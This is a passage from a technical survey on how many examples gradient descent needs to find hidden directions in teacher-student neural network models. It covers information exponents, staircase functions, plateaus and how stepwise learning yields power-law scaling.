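Ba and colleagues made this precise by comparing two step sizes for n proportional to d. In the normalisation of the table, a step of order √m is large enough to produce a spike, but each neuron moves only about 1/√m. Refitting the second layer on the new features then lowers the test error, but not below that of the best linear predictor. For odd activations, this remains true after any fixed number of such steps. A step of order m can achieve a lower error than the best linear predictor. When student and teacher both use the error function (an S-shaped curve) as their non-linearity, the test error falls in proportion to d/n,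 whereas a kernel method with n proportional to d would learn none of the non-linear part of the teacher. Their guarantee is useful only for certain pairs of activation and link function, and they expect most teachers to require more than one step.

Finding one direction can also help when the teacher has several. Dandi and colleagues trained the first layer for one step on y = z₁ + z₁z₂, with n proportional to d. The step found only w₁*, but the test error fell far below that of random features, because for a fixed z₁ the product z₁z₂ is linear in z₂, and linear functions need few examples to fit. On y = z₁ + z₂z₃ the same step brought no improvement.

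### A degree-four teacher in 100 dimensions

Damian and colleagues build a complete learning procedure from the first step. They combine the step with weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, and set its strength to exactly cancel the starting weights. Each w_j is then roughly a multiple of Hw_j and lies almost entirely in the hidden subspace. They draw new random constants b_j, freeze the first layer and fit the second by ridge regression. The student is now a fixed-feature method, but its features are functions of r variables instead of d. Fitting a polynomial of degree p therefore takes about r^p examples instead of d^p.

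In total the procedure needs about

d²r + dr^p

examples. The d²r examples are the price of finding the subspace, and they don't depend on the degree of the teacher. The extra factor d in the second term arises because both stages use the same data, which complicates the proof. With fresh examples for the second stage it disappears.

When d = 100, the teacher y = (h₂(z) + h₄(z))/√2 has degree four, one hidden direction and half its variance in each Hermite term. A kernel method needs about d⁴ = 10⁸ examples to learn it, while the network needs about 10⁴ + 10², or roughly 10⁴.

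These figures ignore all constants, which can be large. There are about 4.4 million monomials of degree four in 100 variables, not 100 million, because the count is divided by roughly 4! = 24. The network's figure of 10⁴ leaves out logarithmic factors, an unspecified constant and a penalty for teachers whose matrix H is much weaker in some hidden directions than in others, so it is not a prediction for an actual training run. The counting argument does give a firm limit for the kernel. With 10,000 examples, the kernel can capture on average only about 0.2% of the degree-four part, so its expected test error stays at about 0.5 or more out of a possible 1.

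The advantage also shrinks as the number of hidden directions grows. For degree four and d = 100, the formula gives:

| Hidden directions (r) | Network, d²r + dr⁴ | Kernel method, d⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 100,000,000 |
| 3 | 38,100 | 100,000,000 |
| 10 | 1,100,000 | 100,000,000 |

From r = 5 onwards, most of the network's examples go into fitting the link function and not into finding the subspace.

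Damian and colleagues tested the same link function at d = 10, with noisy labels and networks of 100 and 1,000 neurons. Random features and the neural tangent kernel learned the quadratic half of the teacher, and their error levelled off at about 0.5. The network's error fell from 1 to nearly 0 without levelling off at 0.5, as one would expect if the quadratic part reveals the direction and the second layer then fits the whole link function at once. The experiment can show the gap, but it can hardly confirm the exponents at such a small d. Dandi and colleagues worked at d = 512, with two hidden directions and 1,024 neurons. They subtracted the linear part of the labels, took one gradient step and then refit the second layer. With about d² examples, this beat a quadratic kernel.

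A transfer experiment gives more direct evidence that the network learned the direction. Damian and colleagues trained a network on a teacher with a quadratic and a cubic part, then replaced the teacher with the cubic part alone and retrained only the second layer. If the original training used at least d² examples, a few new ones were enough for a better-than-trivial error, and the error fell quickly as more were added. With few original examples, the network needed about d³ new ones, as many as a kernel method starting from nothing.

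### What the proofs assume

The proofs analyse a simpler procedure than ordinary training. All three papers train the first layer while keeping the second fixed, then freeze the first and fit the second. Ba and colleagues use fresh examples for that fit so that the trained first-layer weights don't depend on the data used to fit the second. Damian and colleagues use the paired starting weights for convenience and think a small random start could replace them, but they leave training both layers at once as an open problem.

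The condition that H has rank r restricts the teacher, and it can't be dropped. If the teacher is h₄(z) alone, its average second derivative H is zero, so the quadratic term vanishes. One large step then needs about d⁴ examples, the same power of d as a kernel method. Feature learning saves examples here only if the teacher also has a low-degree part that reveals the direction.

The network's rate included d² because the analysis used only one gradient step. Damian and colleagues suspected that this rate was too high, since other algorithms learn quadratic teachers from about d examples. Later in 2022, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD with many steps needs only slightly more than order d examples when the teacher has a single hidden direction and an increasing link function, even if that function is a polynomial of high odd degree. The similar rate that Zhang and colleagues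 proved for polynomial teachers comes from taking several first-layer steps, which amplify the hidden directions relative to the noise.

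## What decides how many examples gradient descent needs to find one hidden direction?

A single large gradient step needs about d² examples to find the hidden direction w* when y = z², and about d³ when y = z³ − 3z. Many small steps, each on a fresh example, need roughly d log d examples when y = z² and d² when y = z³ − 3z. For both methods, the link function's information exponent determines the power of d.

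### The information exponent

The information exponent s is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the link function has a non-zero Hermite coefficient α_k. The constant term α₀ is excluded because it doesn't depend on w*. Ben Arous and colleagues define s as the degree of the first non-constant term when the expected loss is expanded in powers of ρ around zero. The two definitions agree for Gaussian inputs and a student with the correct link function, because the expected loss is then 2 Σ α_k²(1 − ρ^k) plus noise.

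The functions z and z³ − 3z are Hermite polynomials of degrees one and three, so they have s = 1 and s = 3. The Hermite expansion of z² is 1 + (z² − 1), whose only non-constant term has degree two, so s = 2.

The exponent s can differ from the degree of a polynomial. The cubic z³ has s = 1, because the average of z³·z is 3. Every increasing link function g also has s = 1, because the average of g(z)z equals the average slope of g, which is positive. This explains why the rate that Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved for increasing link functions doesn't depend on the degree. The shape of a link function near zero doesn't determine s either. The function z²e^(−z²) looks like z² near zero, but its exponent is 4, while that of z² is 2. The factor e^(−z²) turns the averages that define the coefficients into averages over a narrower Gaussian with variance 1/3. Under that Gaussian, z² and z⁴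 both average 1/3, so the coefficient of z² − 1 is zero.

### How the overlap grows

Take the single-neuron student g(w·x) again and train it by one-pass SGD with step size η, rescaling w to length 1 after every step. Near the equator, where ρ is small, one such step changes the overlap to roughly

ρ + ηcρ^(s−1) + ηξ − Cη²dρ.

The signal term is ηcρ^(s−1), where c = 2sα_s², and it comes from the slope of the expected loss. The term ηξ is the random error in the direction of w*, where ξ has mean zero and size of order 1. The last term comes from the rescaling. A gradient on one example is a multiple of x, which has length about √d, so nearly all of the step points in irrelevant directions. The step makes w longer by a factor of about 1 + Cη²d, and shrinking w back to length 1 also shrinks its overlap with w*.

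ρ grows on average only if the signal exceeds the shrinkage, which requires the step size η to be smaller than about ρ^(s−2)/d. When s ≥ 3, this condition is strictest at the start, where ρ is about 1/√d, and it limits the step size to about d^(−s/2). When s is 1 or 2, a step size of about 1/d works throughout.

The signal then doubles the overlap in about 1/(ηcρ^(s−2)) steps. For s ≥ 3, the first doubling is the slowest, at about d^((s−2)/2) · d^(s/2) = d^(s−1) steps. Each later doubling takes at most half as long as the one before, so the total is of the same order. For s = 2, every doubling takes about d steps, and getting from 1/√d to a fixed overlap takes about ½ log₂ d doublings. For s = 1, the overlap rises at a constant rate. Each step uses one new example, so the number of examples equals the number of steps.

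| Information exponent | Signal per step | Step size | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | ηc | 1/d | d |
| s = 2 | ηcρ | 1/d | d log d |
| s ≥ 3 | ηcρ^(s−1) | d^(−s/2) | d^(s−1) |

This count leaves out the random errors, which add up like a random walk to about η√n after n steps. With η = d^(−s/2) and n = d^(s−1), that is 1/√d, the same size as the starting overlap. For d = 1,000 and s = 3, ignoring constants, a single example moves the overlap by about 0.00003 in a random direction and by a thousandth of that in the right one. After a million examples, both effects have accumulated to about 0.03. If the steps were much larger, the random errors would outweigh the progress in the right direction.

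Ben Arous and colleagues make this sketch rigorous. If n is well below the values in the table, the overlap stays close to zero for the whole run. If n exceeds them by a factor of log d for s = 2, or (log d)² for s ≥ 3, and the step size is right, the overlap tends to 1. For odd s, this guarantee covers only the half of starts with a positive overlap. A neuron that starts with a negative overlap drifts up to the equator and stalls there. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) traces the logarithm for s = 2 to the time that even noise-free gradient descent needs to leave the neighbourhood of the equator, so it isn't a weakness of the proof.

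When s ≥ 3, many small steps need fewer examples than one large step by a factor of d, because a single step has to raise the overlap from 1/√d to a fixed size using the gradient at the starting point, where the signal is weakest. Small steps only have to double the overlap first, and after that the signal is stronger.

### A long search and a short descent

The growth equation also predicts the shape of the learning curve. For s = 3 and a constant step size, 1/ρ falls at a steady rate. At d = 1,000 it starts at about 32, so the first doubling of the overlap, from 0.032 to 0.063, takes more than half of the steps needed to reach 0.5. The last doubling, from 0.25 to 0.5, takes about 7%.

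This progress is even harder to see in the loss than in the overlap. For y = z³ − 3z without noise, the expected loss is 12(1 − ρ³), where ρ is the overlap. After 93% of the steps needed to reach ρ = 0.5, ρ is 0.25 and the loss has fallen by only 1.6%. The test error therefore looks flat and then drops suddenly, even though the overlap rises on average throughout.

Ben Arous and colleagues call the two parts search and descent. They prove that for s ≥ 2 the share of examples used in the descent tends to zero as d grows. In simulations at d = 3,000, they trained a neuron on y = z² with 300,000 examples and on y = z³ − 3z with 90 million, four runs each. The neuron used almost all the data to reach a sizeable overlap, and the runs differed visibly during the search. When they instead started the neuron at an overlap of 0.5 and used 1.5 million examples, the runs for both teachers converged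 quickly and stayed close to the curve for noise-free gradient descent, so s hardly matters once a student has a partly correct direction.

Another test used the same inputs and the same w* for three teachers, z³, z² and z³ − 3z. The time to find the direction differed greatly, even though z³ and z³ − 3z differ only by a linear term. These runs illustrate the ordering but can't measure the exponent of d, because d was the same in all of them.

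### Larger batches, larger steps and wider networks

The derivation used one example per step, a tiny step size and a single neuron that stays on the sphere. The d^(s−1) might be an artefact of these choices, and several papers have tried to relax them.

Up to a point, larger batches reduce the number of steps without changing the total number of examples. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the number of steps is inversely proportional to the batch size for batches of up to about d^(s/2) fresh examples. For s = 3 and d = 1,000, batches of 32,000 would cut the number of steps from a million to about 32, while the total would stay at about a million examples. Beyond that limit, larger batches use more examples without reducing the number of steps. This is because they require large step sizes, at which a term in the squared loss that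 depends only on the student's output overwhelms the signal. The correlation loss, 1 − f(x)y, lacks this term. With it, the batch size can increase almost to d^(s−1), and the number of steps then grows only like a power of log d, but the total number of examples needed doesn't fall.

The restriction to small steps on the sphere was harder to remove. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, study ordinary SGD, in which the weight vectors can change length and the step size η can be as large as about 1/√d. After T steps, a neuron's weight vector is its starting vector minus η times a weighted sum of the inputs seen so far. If the coefficients in that sum were constants, the vector would be a Gaussian random walk, equally likely to point anywhere, and its overlap with w* would remain around 1/√d. But each coefficient depends on its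 input and on everything before it. The main part of the proof shows that the vector still behaves like this random walk as long as the expected gradient is weak and no rare, huge gradient dominates the sum.

Up to logarithmic factors, the student's loss barely changes in the first d^(s−1) steps. This holds for two-layer networks whose width grows like any fixed power of d, with activations such as the ReLU or the sigmoid, so adding neurons doesn't help. For deeper networks, Barzilai and Shamir need a much narrower first layer and an assumption about the gradients that they can't verify in general. Their theorem also assumes the correlation loss and a bounded teacher. It gives a lower bound of about d³ steps for z²e^(−z²), but doesn't formally cover z³ − 3z, which is unbounded.

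### Correlational queries and a smoother loss

For y = z³ − 3z and d = 1,000, one-pass SGD needs on the order of a million examples, although about 1,000 would be enough in principle. To find out how much of this gap gradient methods could close, theorists study correlational statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function h(x) and receives an estimate of the average of y·h(x), which may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. This resembles gradient descent because the gradient of the squared loss is (f(x) − y)∇f(x), where the label y appears only in the product y∇f(x).

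The lower bound for such learners holds because there are enormously many possible teachers and they are almost uncorrelated with one another. Two random directions have an overlap of about 1/√d, so by the correlation formula, two teachers with these directions and information exponent s have a correlation of about d^(−s/2). If τ² is well above d^(−s/2), a single function h can have a correlation above τ with only a few of these teachers. For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer to the query, so each query rules out only a few candidates and the learner would need far too many queries.

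The learner needs a tolerance of about d^(−s/4) to succeed with a reasonable number of queries. The average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, which falls to that tolerance when n is about d^(s/2). For s = 3 and d = 1,000, the tolerance is 0.0056 and n is about 32,000.

*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) showed that a modified SGD achieves this rate. Before computing the gradient on an example, the method replaces the loss at w with its average over many displaced points. Each displaced point is w + λv, rescaled to length 1, where v is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The displacement λ can be as large as d^(1/4). At d = 1,000 this is 5.6, which puts the points about 80 degrees away from w. Because the student's function is known, the averaging takes more computation but no extra examples.

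It seems odd that looking so far away should help. Take s = 3, where the informative part of the loss is proportional to −ρ³. At a displaced point the overlap is proportional to ρ + λζ, where ζ = v·w* is random, has size about 1/√d and is as often positive as negative. The average of (ρ + λζ)³ is

ρ³ + 3ρλ²/d,

since the terms with odd powers of ζ cancel. The smoothed loss has a term linear in ρ, so it is no longer flat at the equator. After rescaling, the signal at the start is in fact weaker than before, by a factor of about λ. But the gradient noise has fallen by a factor of about λ³, because the noise at different displaced points partly cancels. The ratio of signal to noise therefore improves by about λ², up to λ = d^(1/4). Beyond that, the displaced points resemble one another too much for further cancellation.

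Smoothing helps until the overlap reaches about d^(−1/4), or 0.18 at d = 1,000. Ordinary growth from there takes about d^(3/2) more examples, so the total is also of order d^(3/2).

An extreme version needs no gradient descent for its first stage. As λ grows without limit, the method for s = 3 turns into what Bruna and Hsu describe as a partial trace estimator, which amounts to averaging the vectors

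y(|x|² − d − 2)x

over the examples. For y = z³ − 3z, this average has an expected length of 6 along w* and zero in every other direction. With 32,000 examples at d = 1,000, its noise has length about 19, so its overlap with w* is about 0.3, ten times that of a random start. Gradient descent can then finish the job.

| Link function | s | One-pass SGD | With smoothing | In principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
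| z | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

These are orders of magnitude for d = 1,000, without constants or most logarithmic factors. For s = 1 and s = 2, smoothing doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, except perhaps by a logarithmic factor.

Damian and colleagues tested the exponents by training on normalised Hermite teachers of degree 3, 4 and 5, with d doubling from 256 to 8,192 and ten runs per setting. They counted the examples needed to raise ρ² from 1/d to 0.5. The fitted powers of d were 1.5, 2.1 and 2.5, close to the 1.5, 2 and 2.5 that the theory predicts with smoothing, and well below the 2, 3 and 4 it predicts without smoothing. The constant factors were large, however. Even at d = 256, where d^(3/2) is about 4,000, the runs took hundreds of thousands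 of examples or more, partly because the step size was deliberately small.

The lower bound is weaker evidence about gradient descent than the experiments suggest. An adversary may choose the errors in a statistical query model, whereas SGD's errors are random, so Damian and colleagues call the connection between the two heuristic. Barzilai and Shamir give cases where the analogy misleads. No statistical query algorithm can efficiently learn parities of many bits, but SGD can learn them efficiently on a specially constructed network.

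Damian and colleagues also conjecture that well-tuned mini-batch SGD might need only on the order of d^(s/2) examples without explicit smoothing, because its own noise averages the loss over nearby points. This now looks doubtful when each example is used only once. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound applies to SGD with one example per step, and they expect it to extend to batches. If the conjecture is right, it probably holds only when training reuses examples.

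### Is it a property of the target?

The value of s reflects the algorithm as well as the teacher, so it does not measure the teacher's difficulty alone. Its definition involves the average of y times a polynomial, and the gradient of a squared or correlation loss depends on this kind of average when every example is new.

Even with the algorithm fixed, s predicts the number of examples only if the link function stays the same as d grows. Adding a small linear term to the cubic, y = z³ − 3z + εz, lowers s from 3 to 1 for any non-zero ε. At the starting overlap, however, the linear term contributes ε² to the slope of the loss and the cubic term contributes 18/d, so for d = 1,000 the cubic term is larger unless ε exceeds about 0.13. The rapidly oscillating teacher y = sin(√d z) also has s = 1, but its linear coefficient is √d·e^(−d/2), far too small for SGD to detect. Barzilai and Shamir prove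 that ordinary SGD on a two-layer network makes essentially no progress on this teacher in e^(d^(1/3)) steps, a number that grows faster than any power of d.

If the student's activation σ differs from g, the relevant degree is the lowest one at which both have non-zero coefficients. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that if the teacher has parts of degree two and four but the student's activation lacks the degree-two part, the exponent is 4 instead of 2, and the number of examples grows like d³ instead of d log d. If the student has both parts but the wrong sign on the degree-four part, it can partly align with the direction quickly and then get stuck. When the two contributions to the loss are equal and opposite, the overlap settles at 1/√2, an angle of 45 degrees.

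Transforming the labels can lower s without adding any information. The product of (z³ − 3z)² and z² − 1 averages 36 rather than zero, so squaring every label before training reduces s from 3 to 2, and the number of examples needed from about d² to about d log d. The lowest value that any such transformation can achieve is called the generative exponent, which is 1 or 2 for every polynomial, as Awano and Suzuki note. According to *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), s stops being informative about SGD's performance when the learner gathers data interactively, so that the examples are no longer independent draws from one distribution.

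Some training procedures transform the labels as a side effect. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, update the second layer on an example and then the first layer on the same example. The new second-layer weight contains y, so the first-layer gradient contains a term in y². If the second layer's learning rate is large enough, this term dominates, and the number of examples needed to learn z³ − 3z is almost proportional to d. If the learning rate is small, s still determines the number. Taking two gradient steps in a row on each example has a similar effect, and *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) proves that such repetition can overcome the limit that the information exponent sets for SGD.

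## In what order are several hidden directions learned, and can this explain scaling laws?

With one hidden direction, a student spends most of its training near the equator, almost perpendicular to that direction, and then learns it quickly. With several, it can repeat this process for each direction, and the directions it has already learned can shorten the search for the next. Its test error then falls in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. A language model's loss instead falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of training examples. Several papers since 2025 show that many small drops can add up to such a curve.

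### The plateau before the neurons specialise

Suppose the teacher adds up r neurons with orthogonal directions, y = σ(z₁) + … + σ(z_r), where z_j = w_j*·x. The student adds up m neurons σ(u_i), where u_i = w_i·x, and its second layer stays fixed. For each example, one-pass SGD with step size η/d adds (η/d) e σ′(u_i) x to w_i, where e is the label minus the student's output. Taking scalar products with the weight vectors and averaging gives Saad and Solla's equations for R_ij = w_i·w_j* and Q_ik = w_i·w_k:

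dR_ij/dt = η E[e σ′(u_i) z_j]

dQ_ik/dt = η E[e σ′(u_i) u_k + e σ′(u_k) u_i] + η² E[e² σ′(u_i) σ′(u_k)].

Time t is the number of examples divided by d. The η² term arises because each input has a squared length of about d. Label noise affects only this term, since noise with mean zero averages out of the others.

For S-shaped activations, Goldt and colleagues describe a long plateau during which every student neuron overlaps roughly equally with every teacher neuron. Each student neuron then specialises, becoming strongly correlated with a single teacher neuron, and the test error falls sharply.

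The student neurons first come together because the linear part of the activation pulls them all towards the sum w₁* + … + w_r*, as it does in a single large gradient step. With four teacher neurons, the direction of this sum has an overlap of 1/2 with each of them. Student neurons with identical weights would receive identical updates, so they can separate only through the small differences left over from the random initialisation. These differences at first grow in proportion to their size, so the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of their size when it begins.

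Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, tested whether a wider student might leave a plateau sooner because more of its neurons could start in a favourable position by chance. Their teacher averages z₁², …, z_r², and their student averages m squares. The student's weight vectors first adjust their lengths, which lowers the loss without aligning them with the teacher's directions. The loss then stays almost flat while the overlaps with those directions grow exponentially from about 1/√d, each independently of the others. Because squares have no linear part, the neurons on this plateau haven't found even an average direction.

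The best learning rate turned out to be proportional to m. At that rate, the loss falls below its plateau by a fraction that grows, on average, like

(4/d) e^(16t/r) / (1 + 2/r − m/(m + 2)),

where t is time multiplied by the learning rate. The student's width changes only the factor in front of the exponential, and the teacher's width sets the timescale. For r = 3 and d = 10,000, we can extrapolate the formula to the point where the loss has halved. Going from three student neurons to infinitely many then shortens the escape by only about 7%.

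These students never specialise in the usual sense. Rotating the axes within the hidden subspace leaves z₁² + … + z_r² unchanged, so the labels determine the subspace but not the individual teacher neurons. Of the many solutions with zero loss, the student reaches the one closest to its random start.

The activation function also affects what extra neurons do after the plateau. Goldt and colleagues trained students with five neurons on teachers with two. The sigmoidal students specialised, while in the ReLU students all five neurons kept some overlap with the teacher's neurons. When they trained both layers of ReLU students from small random weights, SGD did not reach the better solutions that existed.

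### How one direction reveals the next

The hidden directions in these examples all have the same role. In other teachers, some directions are invisible to gradient descent until the student has found others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied this with inputs whose coordinates are independent random signs, +1 or −1. The label depends on a few of these coordinates, and the student has to find out which. They compare two teachers:

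y = z₁z₂z₃ and y = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either of them. A two-layer network trained by one-pass SGD can learn the second, but not the first, from a number of examples proportional to d.

At the start of training, each of a neuron's weights has size about 1/√d. While the student's output is negligible, SGD changes the neuron's weight on z₁ at a rate proportional to E[y z₁ σ′(w·x)]. For y = z₁z₂z₃, this is the correlation between z₂z₃ and σ′(w·x), because z₁² = 1. When we expand σ′ in powers of w·x, the product z₂z₃ first appears in the quadratic term, with a coefficient proportional to w₂w₃, or about 1/d. By symmetry, the other two weights receive equally weak signals, so the neuron has to learn all three coordinates at once.

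In the second teacher, the term z₁ gives w₁ a signal of order 1, whatever the other weights are. The term z₁z₂ gives w₂ a signal proportional to w₁, which is weak at first but becomes strong as soon as w₁ has grown. In the same way, z₁z₂z₃ gives w₃ a signal proportional to w₁w₂. For d = 1,000 the signals have roughly these sizes, leaving out constants:

| Teacher and stage | Signal for w₁ | Signal for w₂ | Signal for w₃ |
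|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃, at the start | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, at the start | 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| The same, once w₁ is large | found | 1 | 0.03 |
| The same, once w₁ and w₂ are large | found | found | 1 |

The second teacher contains the first as one of its terms, so adding terms to a function can make it much easier to learn.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its monomials can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. Abbe and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for learning from order d examples in their setting, and almost sufficient. The exceptions are certain symmetric functions, which form a set of measure zero. Each monomial doesn't have to contain the one before it, so z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property. But z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ lacks it, because z₃z₄ adds two new coordinates at once.

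Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this yes-or-no condition into a number, the leap. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one monomial adds when the monomials are ordered to make this number as small as possible. It is 1 for z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ and 3 for z₁z₂z₃. With Gaussian inputs, products of Hermite polynomials replace the monomials, and each new direction counts as many times as its degree. The teacher h₃(z₁) therefore has leap 3, and for a single hidden direction the leap equals the information exponent. High-degree terms do not raise the leap if easier terms have already revealed their directions. For example, h₂(z₁) + h₂(z₂) + h₂(z₃) + h₃(z₁)h₈(z₃) has leap 2.

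Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, up to logarithmic factors, one-pass SGD needs d steps for a leap of 1 or 2 and d^(leap − 1) steps for larger leaps. At d = 1,000 that means about a thousand steps for the staircase and a million for z₁z₂z₃. (Training that transforms the labels or reuses examples can do better, and a smaller number, the generative leap, then takes over.)

They illustrate the conjecture with 300 neurons, d = 100 and the teacher

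y = z₁ + z₁⋯z₅ + z₁⋯z₉ + z₁⋯z₁₄.

The target function's successive terms introduce one, four, four and five new coordinates. When both layers were trained at once, the test error dropped four times, after plateaus of roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

They prove a narrower result than the conjecture. The theorem covers a class of functions of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained one layer at a time with projected gradient steps. It establishes the sequence of plateaus and drops only when the leaps grow, so it does not cover cases where a hard step comes before an easy one.

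### From saddle to saddle

Each plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe how a two-layer network moves between saddles when its weights start close to zero. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron turns much faster than it grows, so while the loss stays flat, it can align with the residual, the part of the label that the active neurons don't yet account for. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to become active. The loss then drops, and the neurons that are still dormant turn towards the new residual.

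This description predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in several architectures. For diagonal linear networks, where each pair of weights acts on one input coordinate, Kunin and colleagues prove that it becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero, but there is no general proof.

A two-layer linear network learns the singular directions of its target matrix one after another. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the time at which a direction is learned is inversely proportional to its singular value, so a direction half as strong takes twice as long to appear. The wait near each saddle grows like the logarithm of one over the scale of the initial weights, and the move to the next saddle is short. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that SGD noise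 makes little difference to this pattern in deep linear networks.

### What the simplified analyses leave out

Many proofs about several hidden directions simplify the problem by starting from tiny weights or by using the correlation loss, which ignores how the student's neurons affect one another. Two papers from 2026 each removed one of these simplifications and found a new mechanism.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest case with a Saad–Solla plateau, in which the teacher and the student have two ReLU neurons each. A single ReLU neuron has information exponent 1, but the sum of two has leap 2. This can be seen by using one coordinate along the bisector of the two teacher directions and another along their difference. Swapping the two teacher neurons reverses the sign of the difference coordinate but leaves the label unchanged, so the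 label has no term linear in that coordinate, and the first informative term is quadratic.

Starting from small weights, both student neurons first turn towards the bisector of the two teacher directions and approach a saddle. They then split along the difference between the teacher directions and specialise. If the teacher directions are at right angles, the loss has already fallen by about 87% before the split, so the error can be fairly low when the student has found only the bisector.

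The student neurons separate because the squared loss penalises two of them for producing the same output. Li and colleagues prove that the correlation loss can't separate them. If the teacher directions are at most 90 degrees apart, the only minimum of that loss among student weights of length 1 has every neuron pointing along the average teacher direction, however many neurons the student has. With the squared loss, every point where the gradient vanishes and both student weights are non-zero is either a saddle or a perfect solution, so there are no bad local minima there. These results describe gradient descent with infinitely small steps on unlimited data. The bound on the escape time, which grows like log d, also requires a specially structured initialisation.

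Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, kept the squared loss and started from weight vectors of the usual length, about 1. The student's output is then substantial from the first step, and its neurons interact throughout training. The teacher sums r neurons that are identical except for their directions, which are orthogonal. Their activation is even, so only even Hermite degrees occur.

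The student still reduces the loss in order of degree, fitting first the average label, then the degree-two part and finally the higher degrees. From the degree-two part, z₁² + … + z_r² − r, the student learns only the hidden subspace, because this expression is the same for any choice of orthogonal axes within it. The student must learn the individual directions from the terms of degree four and above, which takes about r times as long, up to logarithmic factors.

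The neurons get there differently. With small starting weights, each useful neuron amplifies its own weak overlap with the teacher. Here, the average squared length of the weight vectors is almost fixed once the student has fitted the average label, so one component can grow only if another shrinks. Weight first moves from the irrelevant directions into the hidden subspace, then from poorly aligned neurons to well-aligned ones.

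Zhou and colleagues observed the same stages in ordinary gradient descent with d = 100, r = 20, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples. Their theorem requires at least d³ neurons, which would be a million at this d, and slightly more than d³ examples. It also assumes that the training rule is altered for a short interval. They don't consider these numbers optimal, so the theorem is better evidence for the order in which directions are learned than for how many neurons and examples are needed to learn them.

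### Many small steps add up to a power law

In all these teachers, the student finds the directions one after another because some are harder to detect. They can also differ in strength. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study the teacher

y = a₁σ(z₁) + a₂σ(z₂) + … + a_rσ(z_r),

where r is now large and the strengths follow a power law, a_j = j^(−γ), up to a common factor. The activation σ is even, with an information exponent above 2.

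Take σ = h₄ and suppose that each direction has its own student neuron and that the neurons don't interfere. While the overlap ρ_j with direction j is small, its square q_j grows according to

dq_j/dt = 8a_j q_j², so q_j(t) = 1/(1/q_j(0) − 8a_j t).

The solution becomes infinite at T_j = 1/(8a_j q_j(0)), which is when the student finds direction j. In reality, the overlap levels off at 1. The change is abrupt, because after 90% of this time q_j is still only ten times its tiny initial value. If all the initial overlaps are equal, T_j is inversely proportional to a_j, so T_j = T₁ j^γ.

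Finding direction j removes a_j² = j^(−2γ) from the loss. By the time the student has found the first p directions, what remains is

L = Σ j^(−2γ), summed over j > p, ≈ ∫ s^(−2γ) ds from p to ∞ = p^(1−2γ)/(2γ − 1).

The integral is finite if γ > 1/2. Since the student finds direction p at time t = T₁p^γ, we can replace p with (t/T₁)^(1/γ), which gives

L(t) ≈ (t/T₁)^(−(2γ−1)/γ)/(2γ − 1).

With γ = 1 the loss is inversely proportional to time. The exact sum, for infinitely many directions, approaches this law quickly:

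| Directions found | Time | Remaining loss | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₁ | 0.645 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 T₁ | 0.0952 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 T₁ | 0.00995 | 0.01 |

Learning each direction still causes a sudden drop in the loss, but the hundredth drop removes only about 1% of what remains, which is too small to see on a plot spanning several orders of magnitude.

The hard part of the proof is showing that the neurons are almost independent. A student neuron can be attracted to several teacher directions, and the neurons also interact through the squared loss. Ren and colleagues show that both effects stay small when the weights start very small. Once the student has learned a direction, that direction drops out of the residual and no longer attracts other neurons. Both layers train together, and the length of each neuron's first-layer weight vector serves as its second-layer weight. The theorem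 holds only if the number of directions grows no faster than a small power of d.

In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) proved the same exponent for quadratic neurons, whose information exponent is 2. The overlap then grows exponentially, and the search takes time proportional to (log d)/a_j. This time is again inversely proportional to the strength, and the derivation of the exponent uses nothing else about the activation. When γ > 1/2, slightly more than order d examples are enough to approach the lowest error a student of fixed width can reach, while a kernel method would need d². When γ < 1/2, the weak directions together carry most of the variance, so the student has to find a sizeable fraction of all r directions. The proof then requires about dr^(1+γ) examples, although Ben Arous and colleagues suspect that dr would be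 enough.

### Width, examples and compute

A student with m neurons can find only about m directions, so a loss of about m^(1−2γ) remains however long it trains. Adding this to the previous result gives a sum of two power laws, one in training time and one in model size. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that this sum resembles the formulas researchers have fitted to language models.

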